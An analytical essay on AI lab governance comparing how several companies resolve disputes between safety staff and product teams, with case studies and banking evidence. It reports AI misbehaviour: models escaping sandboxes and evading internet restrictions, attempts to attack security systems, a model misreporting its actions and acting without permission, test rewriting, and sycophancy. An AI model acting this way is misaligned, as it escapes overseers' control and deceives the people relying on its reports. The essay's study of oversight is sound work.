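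Staff now write the Safeguards Report. OpenAI expects it to list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, show how well the safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk, and state any notable limits in the evidence. Suppose the testers needed six hours to find a jailbreak, and the monitoring team needed two days to notice and ban the account that used it. The product team might think this is good enough because few attackers would spend six hours on a jailbreak. The SAG might disagree because two days is enough time to attack a hospital.

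The SAG again has three options. It can recommend the release, ask for better evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. It chooses the last, recommending that only vetted security firms get the model until the monitoring team can catch an abusive account within an hour. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a limited release is a more natural proposal than an open-ended refusal.

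The recommendation goes to the chief executive, who can accept it and delay the public launch. If he rejects it, the launch goes ahead on the original date, and the SAG can take no further step under Appendix B.

It isn't clear whether the chief executive would have broken the framework by launching. The objectors are supported by OpenAI's statements that a High model must have sufficient safeguards before release and that the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they are sufficient. But leadership is responsible for "accepting any residual risks", and the chief executive could say that he read the same report and judged the remaining risk to be small enough. An employee who disagreed could report a violation under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate such reports appropriately. The investigators would probably conclude that the chief executive had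 used a power that the framework gives him. OpenAI could more easily hold him to the rule if it required him to state in writing why the SAG was wrong.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and colleagues who asked for a summary could learn that the chief executive had overruled the group. The public might not find out. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and to describe the safeguards on High models, with redactions where necessary, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. It could accurately describe the two-day monitoring system without disclosing that its advisers thought the system inadequate.

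The board could still reverse the decision if it heard about the dispute in time. After the launch, OpenAI would have to review the safeguards again if it found reasonable evidence that they weren't working. In this example, that evidence might be the attack on the hospital.

### The same objection at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the objection would go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under the versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2024 and 2025, staff wrote reports on capabilities and safeguards much like OpenAI's, and the company sought internal and external comments on them. The chief executive and the RSO then made the final decision together. If they decided to proceed, they first had to send the decision, the reports and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, summarises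 this as escalation to the board and the trust in high-risk cases.

The RSO also received staff reports that the company was breaking the policy and had to notify the board promptly if a breach created a material risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Appendix B doesn't assign these duties to any single person. The board had to approve changes to the RSO's policy, after consultation with the LTBT, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework himself.

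Under version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, the two officers' main task is now to approve the regular Risk Report, which covers the company's models together. In the imagined case, staff who thought the monitoring too slow could submit a written criticism, which would go to the board and the LTBT with the report. This is the clearest advantage of Anthropic's procedure over OpenAI's, because the directors would learn of the objection without having to ask.

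The RSO's own objection would count for even more. The chief executive and the RSO must both approve, so either can refuse, and a chief executive who went ahead alone would be visibly departing from the policy. However, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a rule for breaking a deadlock, or for appointing and removing the RSO. A chief executive who can replace the RSO can eventually get the second approval. This matters less while the RSO is a founder, such as Jared Kaplan, than it would if the RSO were an ordinary employee.

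Version 3 also gave the RSO less to enforce, because it dropped the promise to pause. The RSO could once have argued that the policy forbade the company to continue, but now more often has to argue that continuing is unwise, which a chief executive can more easily dispute. Anthropic has a stronger procedure than OpenAI for raising an objection, but since February 2026 it has had fewer firm commitments to base one on.

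### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds, and alert thresholds that warn when a model may be getting close to a critical level. According to the passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. The passage's examples are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

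These councils approve plans, whereas OpenAI's SAG only makes recommendations. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical level only after the appropriate body found the safety case adequate. On paper, a council could stop a release by withholding approval. If the imagined hacking model were Google's, the people worried about the monitoring delay would have to persuade the council that the safety case was too weak.

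But Google introduces the list of councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which council would hear the objection, or whether one council's approval is enough. If Google can choose the council, it may be able to choose the one more likely to approve the release. A council would be a real check on management if most of its members were safety staff, but not if they were executives who wanted the release. Google's framework has no clear rule on membership, or on whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind or of Google can overrule a council.

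### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first full frameworks in 2025. The companies may have revised their decision rules since, so the description below covers the 2025 texts.

Meta's framework barred the release of a model that could provide significant help toward a catastrophic attack until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop development. These limits resemble OpenAI's 2023 score limits, and someone who objects to a release can cite them. A leadership team reviewed the evidence and could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta didn't give a safety leader a separate vote or describe a way to appeal the team's decision.

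Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They received the test results and a recommendation, which had to include a case that the safeguards were adequate and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This requirement puts the burden of proof on those who want the release, which helps a safety leader who has doubts. But Microsoft didn't require anyone to attach the case against deployment.

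xAI concentrated on numbers. In August 2025, for example, it set itself the goal of having its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects. A limit like this is easy to check, and an employee could object to a release simply by showing that the model had failed. xAI also planned to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. It didn't say whether they could stop a launch, and a person who is responsible for a risk but can't hold back the model may end up with little more than the blame.

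### The rules compared

In the table, "unstated" means that the company's published framework has no clear rule on the point.

| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who appoints the adviser | Who can reverse the decision | Record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or a person he designates | The same person | Board | Company documents the SAG's reasoning; no duty to publish it or to record individual dissent |
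| Anthropic, February 2026 | Staff, through reports and internal criticism | Chief executive and RSO together, for Risk Reports | Unstated for the RSO | Unstated; board and LTBT receive the report | Internal criticism goes to the board and LTBT; duty to publish it unclear |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Unstated | One or more internal councils | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Meta, 2025 | Staff who assess the risk | A leadership team | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
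| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated for risk owners | Unstated | Unstated |

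## What happens when safety staff and product teams disagree?

In publicly documented disputes, companies have tended to go ahead with launches when safety staff could only object to the process or say they felt uneasy about the model. Companies have held back when tests showed a clear failure or when their models had already caused problems outside the company. No public account describes a safety leader stopping a release that the chief executive wanted.

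### The GPT-4 test in India

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it shared a review body called the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, which was building OpenAI's models into the Bing search engine. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged to the New York Times reporter Roose (2024) that in late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that this version drew some of its answers from an early GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test only from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the product more widely.

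Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first said that the tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, which made Kokotajlo's claim about the tests look weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the claim as his only specific complaint in the article and reported Microsoft's denial. Microsoft then reversed itself, with Shaw saying that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

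Microsoft admitted skipping the review after first denying it, so the evidence for that is very good. The evidence about the board's later conduct is weaker, because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him and a "later approval" could have been a serious review or a formality.

The OpenAI statement Roose quotes defends the company's safety record in general and doesn't mention India. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned its partner Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead. If that is right, OpenAI, like many safety teams, could give a warning but not enforce it.

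The test probably did little harm. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in the case in May 2026. She said that the model didn't present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Her concession about the risk is more believable because it didn't help their case.

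OpenAI's directors could have intervened, but they lacked an accurate account of what the joint safety committee had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts. According to the excerpt, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the Indian test.

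### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published the previous December. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the safety testing began. Three unnamed people told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date company leaders had set. Employees complained, but the testers still compressed the work into a single week.

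The employees expected the model to pass. They complained that OpenAI treated the new procedure as an afterthought, and nobody in the report claims to have found a dangerous ability that the company ignored. The case is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears, though it still shows that the tests had to fit the release date.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". In April the representative had warned company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be short. They agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

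The fallback was sensible because it let the testers keep the new version off the market without having to persuade anyone to cancel the launch, and product teams are more likely to accept a substitute than a cancellation. But it depended on any alarming result appearing within the week. The team had also warned the SAG that there would be little time to analyse the results, so the SAG's right to ask for more evidence would have been hard to use.

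Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. The preparedness representative said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and it promised more time in future.

Fortune (2024) later reported, also from unnamed sources, that testing took nine days. The two figures may count different parts of the work, but both are short. OpenAI's representatives accept that the schedule was tight, so the remaining dispute is whether the tests were good enough, which outsiders can't settle without seeing them.

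OpenAI's promise of more time doesn't seem to have lasted. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some of the reduction could come from better automated tests, which are faster than human evaluators, but laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse a model are harder to speed up.

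### The update that felt "off"

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Altman acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", according to a photograph caption in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025).

That May, OpenAI described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers'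 impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI didn't say who made the decision or report that any tester asked for a delay, so it is unclear how much of a dispute there was. The company seems to have treated the testers' opinion as one piece of evidence among several. The evidence on the main point is strong because OpenAI was admitting its own mistake, but it comes only from the company.

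The mistake was understandable. Companies collect numbers because impressions are unreliable, and letting any uneasy tester block a launch would stop many good ones. But user approval was a particularly bad measure here, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and other tests looked good. In principle, a tester with a similar worry can now cite that promise.

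### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

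In a separate case in early August, tests of Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, showed large advances in hacking ability over a few days. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

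OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Mia Glaese, a safety leader at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Constantin.

The effects of the break-in and the Astra results are hard to separate. OpenAI told Axios and other reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. But on September 1 it wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its systems. The incident probably caused the initial pause, and the Astra results made it longer and stricter. Without the break-in, the framework might still have slowed Astra, but OpenAI would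 have had much less reason to examine its training systems as a whole.

The company already had a monitoring system that could have helped. It used the system on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not on every model that used tools. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. No public account shows whether safety staff had asked for wider coverage and been refused, or had also underestimated the model. More authority for safety leaders would have helped in the first case, but in the second they would have needed better forecasts.

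Altman said it was "a good time to slow down". OpenAI's accounts attribute the pause to the company as a whole and don't identify anyone who ordered it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the break-in and received regular briefings, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI said in late July that it would take the completed review to the committee and the SAG. The first stop had already happened by then, so this statement doesn't show that the SAG ordered it.

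The August changes did give safety staff a practical power to interrupt work. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the April 2025 dispute, by contrast, OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the uncertainty.

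OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that only a small group of trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI hadn't published a release date before August, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how long caution delayed the model.

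By then OpenAI had better evidence that it could control Astra. It had tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing an assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In separate jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would be worrying if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also had classifiers and monitoring, and it judged the combination sufficient. Nothing in the public account indicates that a senior safety leader disagreed.

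Less than a month after restarting its largest run, OpenAI had to stop again, and as in July, the stop followed an incident. An agent got past the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI halted the training run involved, then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable systems, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported.

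The September breach was much less serious than the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's response was broad. That may reflect a lower tolerance for risk, the scrutiny the company faced, or both. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other intrusions that OpenAI had disclosed, including attempts on US government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each motive mattered.

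### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of OpenAI cancelling a launch after its own tests, with no reported incident involving the model. Jain gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi: the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told the newspaper that Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused that month.

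The testers were in a much stronger position than those who had worried about GPT-4o in 2025. They had measured the fault and could compare GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had advertised only weeks before as better at staying within its authorised scope. A product manager who wanted to launch GPT-6.1 would have had to explain why customers should accept a newer model that was worse in this respect.

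Launching had some merit because the new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was done, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". An agent that asks permission at every obstacle is safer but not very useful. Jain acknowledged that safety and alignment work involves a trade-off and that the right balance is hard to find.

But the safety objection was also a commercial one, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. Altman said on CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. His description may be modest or simply accurate. Either way, we can learn less from this case about a conflict between safety and profit than the headlines suggested, because both were largely reasons for the same decision.

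OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had introduced two more GPT-6 models the week before and expected to release others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company could also keep the base model and train it further. But thezvi observed that Anthropic had a strong competing model, Opus 5.5, so OpenAI did accept some competitive disadvantage.

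The Journal wrote that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Jain explained the decision publicly and Altman defended it, but neither account establishes who made it. Jain may have recommended against the launch and Altman agreed, or the product team may have dropped the model after seeing the results. The case shows that safety findings can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that the head of safety can stop one over the chief executive's objection.

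### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability several months before OpenAI slowed Astra. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the general public. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

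Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. That can be right only if "slowing" refers to development, because Anthropic had already limited the release of a model for this reason after finishing it and putting it to use.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic said that it had restricted the model's release for reasons other than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which didn't require the restriction. Anthropic's willingness to act without a rule speaks well of it, but the Responsible Scaling Officer couldn't have used the policy to insist on the restriction if the chief executive had wanted a normal launch. Anthropic hasn't published an account of an internal dispute, and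 there may not have been one.

Like OpenAI's cancelled launch, the restricted release had commercial advantages. It gave large customers access to the model and drew attention to its capabilities. These benefits made the decision easier than one that would have left Anthropic with nothing to offer, though they don't make the danger less real.

Restricting a model's release also does not protect outsiders from accidents during testing. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly.

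### What decided these cases

The launch date was decisive in the dispute over testing GPT-4o, because once OpenAI had set it, the burden was on anyone who wanted more testing to justify the extra time. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. The timing suggests that a rival's announcement influenced the schedule, though the complaints in the Washington Post report are about the deadline itself, not the reason for it.

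Competitive pressure didn't always prevail, however. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic had a strong new model on sale. Having something else to sell seems to have helped. The GPT-4o fallback plan worked on the same principle. Safety leaders would do well to ask for such a plan early, when a product team has less to lose by agreeing to it.

The kind of evidence also differed. OpenAI set aside its testers' impressions in 2025 but acted on a measured decline in honesty in 2026. This puts a large burden on the people who choose the tests, because a danger that nobody has learned to measure is likely to get less attention than one that can be measured. Similarly, the missing monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in left the company with less warning from the system it relied on to detect trouble.

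Public exposure often changed what companies did or admitted. Microsoft corrected its denial after the Times published Kokotajlo's account. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after users had seen it. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet.

Safety objections also succeed more often when people elsewhere in the company support them. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that advisers had warned it could become a "suicide coach" and that the age-checking system made too many mistakes. The advisers may have influenced the decision, but investors had also objected, and OpenAI was shifting its attention from consumer experiments to business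 customers and coding tools.

### The disputes that leave no record

These cases are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies. When a safety leader persuades a product manager to wait two weeks, neither usually has a reason to tell a newspaper. Someone who drops an objection may stay silent to protect their job or chances of promotion. Arguments about resources, such as the computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, can also weaken safety work without leading to a disputed launch.

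Counting the known cases would reveal very little about how often safety staff get their way, because the sources have different motives. Much of the evidence that speed took priority over caution comes from former and unnamed employees, and former employees have reason to describe the worst incident they remember. Companies announced most of the cases in which caution took priority, and they have reason to present a delay as a principled choice.

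Even when an employee raises a concern directly with the chief executive, the conversation can leave almost nothing to check. Kokotajlo said he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into guarding against AI's risks. Altman claimed to agree, but Kokotajlo said little changed. Altman had not refused, and the conversation did not lead to a dispute over a particular launch that could be examined afterwards.

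OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training call for written dissents and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to thezvi. These rules could make future disputes easier to follow. If OpenAI applied them to releases too, and let its board read the dissents before each launch, directors could see which warnings the company had rejected and, later, whether they proved right.

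## Should safety leaders be independent of research and product teams?

In July 2026, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who also helps to lead its research. Glaese, previously a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo that Wired obtained, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

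Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and had taken over Safety Systems in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left and co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head and now reports to Glaese. Stan reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement. By August a company spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", but OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the end of the search.

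Chen gave two reasons for the merger. He wrote in the memo that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Both are reasons to think that safety staff will work better under Glaese, but they don't address conflicts between her two duties, such as when a safety team wants to stop a training run that her researchers need. The little-known newsletter aidatumpoint states in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that Glaese reports to Chen. The claim is plausible because Chen announced her new job. If it is right, an objection from Jain has to pass through two people responsible for research progress before it reaches Sam Altman,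 the chief executive.

Seen more favourably, the change arguably gave a safety researcher more control over research, because Glaese came from alignment. The previous head of safety systems had to ask research teams to change how they trained a model, whereas Glaese can presumably order some of those changes herself. Much depends on whether OpenAI judges her mainly by the models she delivers or by the problems she prevents, and it hasn't said.

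The reorganisation also coincided with the departure of Sandhini Agarwal, who in 2025 chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), part of OpenAI's review process. She left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unclear whether she was still the chair, since OpenAI expected that role to rotate.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company said it was simplifying its structure before selling shares to the public.

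OpenAI then denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW published the denial on August 18, and no later report appears to have settled the matter by early December.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. In both, separate leaders handle separate dangers, and nobody disputes that Dylan Scandinaro, the last Head of Preparedness, moved to other work. They disagree about whether a team still exists. OpenAI may mean only that the team still has people and a budget, even though it no longer has its own head. The company could easily clear this up by saying how many people are on the team and who runs it day to day.

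Some dangers span more than one subject. An attacker might use a model's hacking ability to get past a laboratory supplier's security checks, and its knowledge of biology to decide what to steal. A biology lead and a cybersecurity lead could each rate their half of that danger as tolerable, so someone has to assess the two halves together. Jain could do this, since the subject leaders report to her, and so could the SAG. But Jain is also responsible for product safeguards, so she has less time for it than a full-time Head of Preparedness would.

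### Why put safety staff inside research?

The best argument for integration is that many of the decisions that make a model dangerous are much easier to change early in development than late. Suppose researchers reward a coding agent for making its software pass a set of tests, and the agent learns to rewrite the tests. A safety researcher on the team might notice this in the second week and spend a few days correcting the reward. A separate reviewer who first sees the model four months later, just before launch, would find a behavior that months of training had reinforced, and would have to accept a rushed fix or ask the company to abandon the model.

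The Hugging Face break-in that July supports this argument. It happened during testing, so even a fully independent review before the public launch would have come too late. People who understood the test environment had the best chance of preventing the attack.

Safety staff outside research also fall behind, because methods change within months. TNW suggests that a central risk team can also become a place where colleagues file warnings that no one acts on. A product manager may send a concern to the Preparedness team and feel that it has been dealt with.

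These are good reasons for safety staff to sit with researchers, attend their meetings and help design their experiments, but weaker reasons for the head of research to control a safety leader's pay and promotion. Similarly, a hospital's infection-control nurse has to work on the wards, but she doesn't need to report to the surgeon whose operations she may delay.

### Why keep the final judgement separate?

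The argument for independence is about incentives, which can be strong. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, or $3.3 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 5%, delaying its launch by a month would cost the company about $170 million.

Now suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $300 billion in damage, and a month's work on its safeguards would remove that chance. The expected damage is $300 million, which is more than the $170 million cost of the delay, so the delay is worthwhile for society as a whole. But a manager who launches on time will avoid that cost and will look right 999 times out of 1,000.

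This can affect the decision even if the manager is honest. Estimates of rare dangers are always uncertain, and someone who would benefit from a low estimate can find respectable reasons for one. Safety leaders who report to research also risk judging their own work. If Glaese's department designs the safeguards, trains the model and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, she can stop the launch only by admitting that her own department failed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes an independent safety team as a counterweight to people whose job is to make a model faster and more capable.

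Independence creates biases too. A safety leader judged only on preventing disasters is blamed if a model does harm but gains nothing if it is useful, and so will tend to ask for too much delay, even for a model that would help hospitals find flaws in their computer systems. Researchers may also tell an outside reviewer less than they would tell a colleague, so a company that relies entirely on a separate safety department may get firm but badly informed objections.

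The two arguments mostly apply to different tasks. Working closely with the model helps people find and fix dangers, but they can better judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable if they are less involved in the launch.

### Schuett's three lines

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could divide risk management tasks with a standard design that banks and many other large companies already use. Schuett expects it to help an AI company find risks that nobody is responsible for, manage risks more effectively, and give its board a better view of what managers are doing.

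| Line | Who belongs to it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Research and product teams | Find and reduce the risks of their own work |
| Risk function | Risk, compliance and similar specialists | Set requirements, give advice and challenge the builders |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check whether the builders and the risk function are doing their jobs |

In the coding agent example, the builders would be responsible for noticing that it had rewritten the tests and correcting the reward. The risk function would decide how to test for cheating and judge whether the correction had worked. The auditors would check the risk function's work rather than study the agent. They might take 20 recent training runs, check whether the risk function had reviewed each one, and tell the board about any it had missed.

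OpenAI has parts of Schuett's design, but the July reorganisation blurred the boundary between builders and the risk function. The SAG advises on risk, and Jain's staff run tests and challenge results. But Jain reports to Glaese, who is also one of the builders. Under Schuett's design, the two groups can share a building and work together, as long as the people who challenge a decision have some protection from those who made it.

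OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an internal audit of its safety work. Its closest equivalent is the embedded assessors it brought in that November. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut only because a finding is unfavourable. That is better protection than most employees have, but an internal auditor would stay beyond the four months, could choose new subjects without negotiating an agreement for each, and would report to the directors.

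Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy provided for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its own procedures. Such a review can show that a test was late or a document was missing, but not whether the people who approved a model were right to do so.

The design has also failed in practice. British banks had three lines before the 2008 financial crisis. *Changing banking for good* (UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) concluded that the arrangement had given them a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company could adopt the same structure and get the same result, so the status of its risk staff matters at least as much as their place in the structure.

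### What happened at banks with powerful risk officers

Banks offer the best statistical evidence on this question, because there are many of them and listed companies must publish a lot about their executives. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They used annual reports and other filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was.

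Several parts of the index measure the standing of the chief risk officer, the person responsible for risk across the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether the bank had such an officer, whether the officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's total pay compared with the chief executive's. Other parts measure characteristics of the board's risk committee, such as its experience and how often it met.

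Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared US banks' share returns and return on equity during 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as independent directors, mostly didn't go with better results and sometimes went with worse ones. The full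 sample had 372 banks, but fewer than a hundred had details about risk officers, so a few unusual banks could have affected the result.

Neither study proves that powerful risk officers made banks safer. A bank that already avoids dangerous loans may be more willing to give its risk officer a high rank, because the officer will rarely have to refuse anything. A cautious chief executive could also have both given the officer a high rank and made the bank safer.

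Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by using the previous year's score and by comparing each bank with itself at other times. Permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks therefore can't explain the result. But a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and then sell the riskiest assets over the next year. The bank's score would rise first and its risk would fall afterwards, even if the risk officer had done nothing.

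However, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to increase their use of new, risky derivatives. They suggest that many risk officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given risk, and that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for caution. Having a risk officer is different from having a powerful one, so this finding contradicts Ellul and Yerramilli less than it might seem to. It also suggests that an AI company could make itself less safe by appointing a weak safety leader, if its researchers then stop worrying about safety.

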